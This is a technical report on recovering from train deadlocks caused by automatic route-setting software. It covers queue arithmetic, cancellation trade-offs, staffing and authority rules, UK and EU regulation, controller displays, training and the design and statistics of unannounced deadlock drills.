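Automatic restart helps only after the original fault is gone. Vancouver's newer Canada Line had this function from the start, but a fault still disrupted service for nearly 14 hours on 14 January 2026. Technicians had to replace communications cables before normal service resumed, according to Daily Hive's *SkyTrain's Canada Line service disruption ends after 14 hours* (2026). Until then, TransLink ran the line in two parts with a shuttle train between them, so passengers travelling the full line had to change twice.

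### How long the queue lasts

Secondary delay is delay that spreads to trains the original problem did not stop. If trains arrive every $h$ minutes and a blockage lasts $B$ minutes, about $B/h$ trains are waiting when the line reopens. They can leave every $m$ minutes, the shortest safe interval, but others keep arriving behind them. The queue therefore takes

$$T = \frac{B/h}{1/m - 1/h} = \frac{Bm}{h-m}$$

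minutes to clear. On the line through P, a train needs 10 minutes between loops. If eastbound and westbound trains alternate, one can leave in each direction every 20 minutes. Suppose that the timetable has one every 30 minutes and that the blockage lasts an hour. Two trains are then waiting in each direction, and the queue takes two hours to clear.

Spare capacity greatly affects how long the queue takes to clear. If the timetable had a train every 24 minutes, an average of two and a half trains would be waiting in each direction, but clearing them would take five hours. With a train every 20 minutes, the queue would never clear without a gap in the timetable or a cancellation.

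The calculation assumes that the waiting trains have somewhere safe to stand. Two trains in each direction are enough to fill P and Q and cause another deadlock, so the controller has to hold some trains farther out and release them one at a time.

### Restarting gradually or cancelling trains

The next table shows the eastbound trains, timetabled every 30 minutes, from the start of the one-hour blockage. Times are in minutes. In the second version, the railway cancels the train due at minute 30 before it sets out.

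| Due | Leaves if all trains run | Delay | Leaves after one cancellation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 80 | 50 | Cancelled | – |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 90 | 120 | 30 | 100 | 10 |
| 120 | 140 | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| 150 | 160 | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | | 210 | | 90 |

Cancelling one train removes 120 minutes of delay and gets the line back on time an hour sooner. If these are passenger trains and the next one has room, people from the cancelled train can leave on it at minute 80, when their own train would have left. Cancelling the train due at minute 60 as well would save only another 30 minutes.

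Zhan, Wong and colleagues, in *Train Stop Deployment Planning in the Case of Complete Blockage*, express this trade-off as a sum to minimise:

$$\sum_t \gamma_t y_t + \sum_e \mu_e^{+} D_e^{+} + \sum_e \mu_e^{-} D_e^{-}$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the railway cancels train $t$ and 0 if it runs, and $\gamma_t$ is the penalty for cancelling it. $D_e^{+}$ and $D_e^{-}$ are the minutes by which an arrival or departure $e$ is late or early, and each $\mu$ is the penalty per minute. If we count each delay in the table once, at one point per minute, the first cancellation is worthwhile when its penalty is below 120 points, and the second only when its penalty is below 30.

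Zhan and colleagues' model determines where trains should wait during a blockage and which to cancel before they leave their origin. In tests on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line, it quickly produced good plans for disruptions of up to 90 minutes. It does not plan the restart, so the tests do not show whether gradual release or cancellation restores service sooner.

Zhan and colleagues note that Dutch trains often turn back before a blockage, which suits short lines without seat reservations. On long high-speed lines in China and Japan, trains usually wait at stations for the line to reopen, because passengers with reserved seats cannot easily change to another train.

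A railway engineering course at TU Delft lists avoiding cancellations, keeping the disruption local and keeping the plan simple among the aims of disruption management. These aims can conflict. Running every train avoids cancellations but lets the delay spread into the afternoon. Cancelling an eastbound train leaves its crew and vehicles at the wrong end of the line for their next westbound trip. Cancelling one train in each direction keeps the number of crews and vehicles at each end balanced, but planners must still check that each remaining train has a driver with enough working time left.

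A gradual restart can also be too slow. In the Flatland simulations, many trains that waited to enter the network ran out of time to finish their journeys. On the line through P, the controller could release one train in each direction every 20 minutes and cancel a train only if it has not yet set out and its passengers fit on the next one. Freight is harder to move to another train, so delaying a freight train's departure will often be better than cancelling it.

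## Preparing staff and testing the fallback in advance

Whoever approves a railway's fallback arrangements usually has to judge them before anyone has used them in a real deadlock. The operator's plan should therefore state how many people are on duty, what each may authorise, and how long each stage took when staff last practised it.

### Staffing for the worst credible stop

Railways should have enough staff for the largest number of trains that one failure could plausibly stop, not just the usual number. Vancouver's first shutdown affected one control area and its second affected all four, so enough staff for the first would have been too few for the second. A deadlock may begin with four trains, but the count should also include those that queue behind them before somebody stops the software.

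Suppose staff must reach every stopped train within $T$ minutes. If one person needs $a$ minutes to reach the first train and $b$ minutes to deal with it and reach the next, that person can reach

$$k = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{T-a}{b} \right\rfloor$$

trains in time. The brackets mean that the result is rounded down. With a limit of 60 minutes, 30 minutes to the first train and 15 to each further one, each person can reach three trains, so 12 trains need four people. If road traffic stretches the first journey to 45 minutes, each person can reach only two, and the railway needs six people.

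Some tasks, such as reversing an unattended freight train, need two people. Controllers can also become the bottleneck. If each authority takes 3 minutes, one controller needs 36 minutes to authorise 12 trains, even without answering other calls. The approver should compare these figures with the roster for the quietest night shift. Doing this in advance would also provide figures for staffing disputes like the one that followed the Urda collision.

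When trains run without drivers, more staff must travel to a failure. Washington's Red Line could run without a worker in the cab from 2033 under a plan costing nearly $1 billion, according to ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026). Randy Clarke, who heads the city's transit authority, says the authority will still need workers to respond to emergencies. The American debate is partly about whether labour savings justify the initial cost, so any estimate of those savings should account for the wages of these workers.

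### What the British regulator expects

The Office of Rail and Road's principles apply to unattended passenger trains, but the regulator also offers them as a reference for GoA2 and GoA3. Several of the principles go beyond the rule for declaring a train "failed in service".

| Situation | What the principles require |
|---|---|
| Loss of power, control-system failure or a stalled train | The operator and the infrastructure manager follow a plan they agreed in advance: the train limps home, or staff make the train and track safe to approach |
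| Possible evacuation | A prepared plan, with timings, works anywhere on the system and is at least as effective as having staff on board |
| A long stop | Controllers can talk to every carriage for as long as the worst foreseeable incident lasts |
| Restart after an obstacle alarm or an unauthorised door opening | An authorised person first records the suspected cause, the remedy and that it is safe to continue |
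| A person known to be on the track | Trains there stop running unattended |
| Unattended running suspended for more than 24 hours | A train other than an unattended passenger train first checks the whole line |

The approver should check that the numbers in the plan are consistent. In the earlier example of a divided train at GoA4, the last blocked train left P 167 minutes after the controller noticed the deadlock. If the batteries could power the intercom for only 90 minutes, the operator would not meet the communications requirement.

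The principles do not mention deadlock. Under them, a train at P that can confirm it is safe to move does not count as having failed in service, however long it has stood there. The duty to record a cause before restarting covers obstacles, doors and fires, but not routing errors. An approver could ask the operator to set a time limit for working trains that have no route, and to require a record of the cause before automatic routing resumes.

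The regulator's three rescue methods also assume that passengers have left the train. In a deadlock, it may be safer and quicker to keep them on board, so the plan should name the person who decides whether they stay.

### Who may authorise what

Any controller should be able to stop trains at once, but starting them again should require more checks. One workable division is:

| Action | Who may decide | Condition |
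|---|---|---|
| Hold a train or suspend automatic routing | Any controller | None |
| Let staff walk beside the track | The controller for the area | Nearby tracks are blocked |
| Let a train reverse or pass a stop signal | The controller for the area | A second controller agrees and the driver reads the authority back |
| Turn automatic routing back on | The shift manager | The cause is on record and the new plan has passed a deadlock check |
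| Propose an order of moves | Anyone, or the software | No train moves on a proposal alone |

European work on autonomous route setting leaves part of this division unclear. Lamm and colleagues propose that local units at loops and junctions choose routes and pass them to the interlocking. Their specification makes the controller responsible for reviewing and authorising routes and for resolving conflicts, but it also gives the software a function called "Authorise train movement". An operator adopting the design would have to write down whose decision counts when the controller and the software disagree.

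The fallback for a communication failure is also incomplete. In the study's example, a local unit might reroute trains by coordinating with other units, but that coordination requires communication. The example does not specify a person who would take over.

In one scenario in the study, two trains approach one loop, and the local unit favours the closer train, or the higher-priority one if both are equally close. At P, a rule that considered only distance, priority and free track would let E2 in and cause the deadlock. Lamm and colleagues plan to test their system in a laboratory. An approver should ask for a test with several loops and at least four trains.

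One of the cited accident reports shows why limits on controllers matter too. On 17 June 2008, a controller in northern Sweden took over a shift and found that the display did not show the trains' real positions. While the controller was correcting it and handling heavy traffic, the telephone support failed. At 07:16, the controller allowed a shunting movement to a siding at Klockarbäcken.

Half an hour later, the driver of a passenger train called from a red signal on the same line. The display showed no vehicles ahead, so the controller removed the block on the signals. They stayed red, and the controller gave the driver spoken permission to pass. The driver saw that the points ahead were set for the siding and stopped on them. The shunting movement was coming towards the same points, but its supervisor saw the passenger train and stopped in time.

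Lamm and colleagues attribute the incident to out-of-date information and the lack of a separate check. A written limit on the controller's authority could have required that check. Under such a rule, if a signal stayed red for no known reason, the controller could not authorise a train to pass it until a second person had accounted for every movement on the line.

### How the EU AI Act treats railways

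The European Union's AI Act does not directly require human oversight of railway safety components. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. But the Act lists the EU's rail interoperability directive in Section B of Annex I, which covers sectors with their own safety laws. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in those sectors, and that Article 14 is not one of them.

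Article 14 can still affect railways indirectly, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components under the rail directive. Until it adopts such rules, the approver has to rely on existing rail safety law, but can use Article 14 as a checklist.

Amendments adopted in July 2026 left railways in Section B and changed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

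Software that only decides the order of trains, while a separate interlocking prevents collisions, would probably not have a safety function under this test. However, the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. Software that could authorise a train to pass a stop signal would be harder to exclude. Some older route-setting programs may not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, not just follow rules that people wrote.

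The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, which now apply from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards meant to help companies comply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Showing what the software will do next

British controllers have to predict from experience which route the software will set. A better display would list each train's next route, when the software will request it, and which tracks will then be full. For E2, it might read "10:05 Route E2 into P. P and Q will then be full." The message should appear before E2 leaves O at 10:00.

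The same display should show which routes the interlocking has granted, and which areas and trains are automatic and which are manual. It should also show how long each train has stood still compared with its planned wait, so that staff can tell E2's unplanned wait at P from a normal one.

In their part of the ATO human factors report, Julia Lo of the Dutch rail network manager ProRail and colleagues at the University of Twente recommend clear feedback, transparent automation and repeated tests by the people who will use the system. One simple test is to pause a simulation and ask controllers which routes the software will request next. If they predict no better than they did with the old display, the new display has not made the software easier to anticipate. The test should include heavy traffic, when controllers could miss the route that matters in a long list of future routes.

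### What controllers and drivers ranked highest

During the Dutch simulation, Lo and colleagues asked participants to choose and rank the ten most important of 15 factors for a successful move to ATO.

| Rank | Control-room staff | Drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ATO that works well | Pace of the national rollout of ERTMS, the European signalling system | ATO that works well |
| 2 | User involvement in development | ATO that works well | User involvement in development |
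| 3 | Sufficient training | Sufficient training | Sufficient training |
| 4 | User involvement during introduction | Risks from changing roles, such as loss of skill | User involvement during introduction |
| 5 | Allowance for other changes under way | User involvement in development | Risks from changing roles, such as loss of skill |

The ranking is based on 22 usable answers, from 17 control-room staff and five drivers, although the report mentions seven drivers at one point. The overall score multiplies the share of people who chose a factor by 16 minus its average rank. The averages given in the text would put user involvement first with 12.9, ahead of a working system with 11.9 and training with 11.8. The top three factors are therefore clearer than which of them comes first.

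The 15 ranked factors did not include fallback procedures or staffing for failures, so the ranking does not measure how much staff value them. It does support making training a condition for approval. Lo and colleagues advise railways to train operators before the system enters service, including in degraded working, and to assess the readiness of people and organisations as well as the technology's. An approver can ask for the date by which every controller on the roster will have practised recovering from a deadlock, and compare it with the date the software goes live.

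### How much to practise by hand

Controllers keep their skill at manual routing by using it, but practice on live traffic can delay trains. Suppose 20 controllers each route trains by hand for two hours a month on a line with four trains an hour, and each train loses an average of two minutes. The practice then causes 320 minutes of delay a month.

The benefit of practice depends on how often staff need the skill. With the earlier timetable for the line through P, a one-hour blockage causes 420 minutes of delay in both directions combined, and a half-hour blockage causes 120. If practice shortened the blockage from an hour to half an hour, it would save 300 minutes. Such a deadlock would have to happen about once a month for practice to save as much delay as it causes, and deadlocks are much rarer than that.

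Live practice is easier to justify if it also helps with ordinary disruption, which British controllers thought automatic routing handled badly. The safety risk is limited because the interlocking still blocks conflicting routes. But a controller routing by hand could cause a deadlock, so any deadlock check should stay on. Short sessions in light traffic, with a second controller ready to help, would limit any delays.

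Drivers at GoA2 can practise ordinary manual driving on passenger services because automatic protection still works. Moves that bypass this protection, such as reversing or passing a stop signal, are too dangerous to practise among other trains, but staff can learn the decisions in a simulator and the physical work on a closed siding. At GoA4, the people who respond to failures may not drive regularly, so the operator has to schedule practice for them.

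### A deadlock drill without warning

A useful drill tests the whole chain from the software's error to the restored service. It could run as follows:

1. The operator schedules ordinary simulator sessions and puts a deadlock in only some of them. Participants agree in advance to unspecified failures.
2. Other sessions contain a broken-down train, a protective stop or heavy congestion, so that reversing a train is not always the right answer.
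3. The routing software makes the error without raising an alarm. Another train, E3, already has a route towards the blocked loop.
4. Trainers play the drivers by radio. One reads an order back incorrectly, and another reports something that conflicts with the display.
5. The team has only the people, telephones and documents available on a real night shift.
6. Two assessors judge every authority from the recordings, without knowing how long the team took.

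The example times below follow the earlier timelines for a GoA2 train that reverses out of P. They assume one train every 30 minutes in each direction and no cancellations.

| Time to record | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The software requests the route that will cause the deadlock | 10:05 |
| First notice | The controller questions the wait, in words or by an action | 10:25 |
| Override | Neither the software nor an existing route can bring in another train | 10:26 |
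| Correct diagnosis | The controller names the trains that block one another and gives a workable order | 10:31 |
| Safe authority | The driver has correctly read back a complete and correct authority | 10:51 |
| First movement | The authorised train starts | 10:51 |
| Restored service | Trains are back on plan and the automation is in use | 13:22 |

Override comes before diagnosis here, but another team might reverse the order. Assessors should judge when the controller diagnosed the deadlock from what the controller tells drivers and colleagues, because asking directly could reveal the deadlock. To shorten the session, the operator could calculate the last two hours instead of simulating them, but should then label the final time as calculated.

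A deadlock drill can surprise a controller only once, because after the first they will expect another. The first drill is therefore the best test of whether a controller notices a deadlock, while later drills mainly test practised skill. The operator should report first-drill results separately from later ones.

### Reading the results

An average response time can obscure the slowest response, which the fallback most needs to cover. Suppose nine teams issue a safe authority 20 minutes after noticing the deadlock, and a tenth takes 90 minutes. The average is 27 minutes, but if the plan provides supplies for only 30 minutes, the tenth team's passengers would run out. If a team never notices the deadlock, the report should still include its result, for example as "not noticed within 60 minutes", because omitting it would make the other results look typical.

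Assessors should count wrong authorisations separately, because a team that skips checking the points may finish several minutes sooner and improve the average time. They should count an authorisation as wrong even if the driver refuses it or automatic protection stops the train, and should exclude its time from the average for safe authorisations.

A few drills without a wrong authorisation say little about how rare such errors are. If $n$ independent drills produce none, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

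$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If staff make no wrong authorisations in 20 drills, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one authorisation in 1,000 is wrong, the operator would need about 3,000 in a row without an error. The slowest time recorded in 20 drills may also understate how long recovery can take, because there is a 36 per cent chance that the drills include none of the slowest 5 per cent of cases. It takes 59 drills to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Repeated drills with the same two teams give less information than these figures suggest, because the results are not independent.

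A small number of drills is much better at exposing faults in the plan. A single drill can reveal that nobody on the night shift is allowed to authorise a reversal, or that the display does not show E3's route. The operator can correct such a fault and repeat the drill without knowing how often it would have mattered. A simulator cannot show how long it takes to walk beside a train in the dark, so staff should time the walk at the most remote loop on the line.
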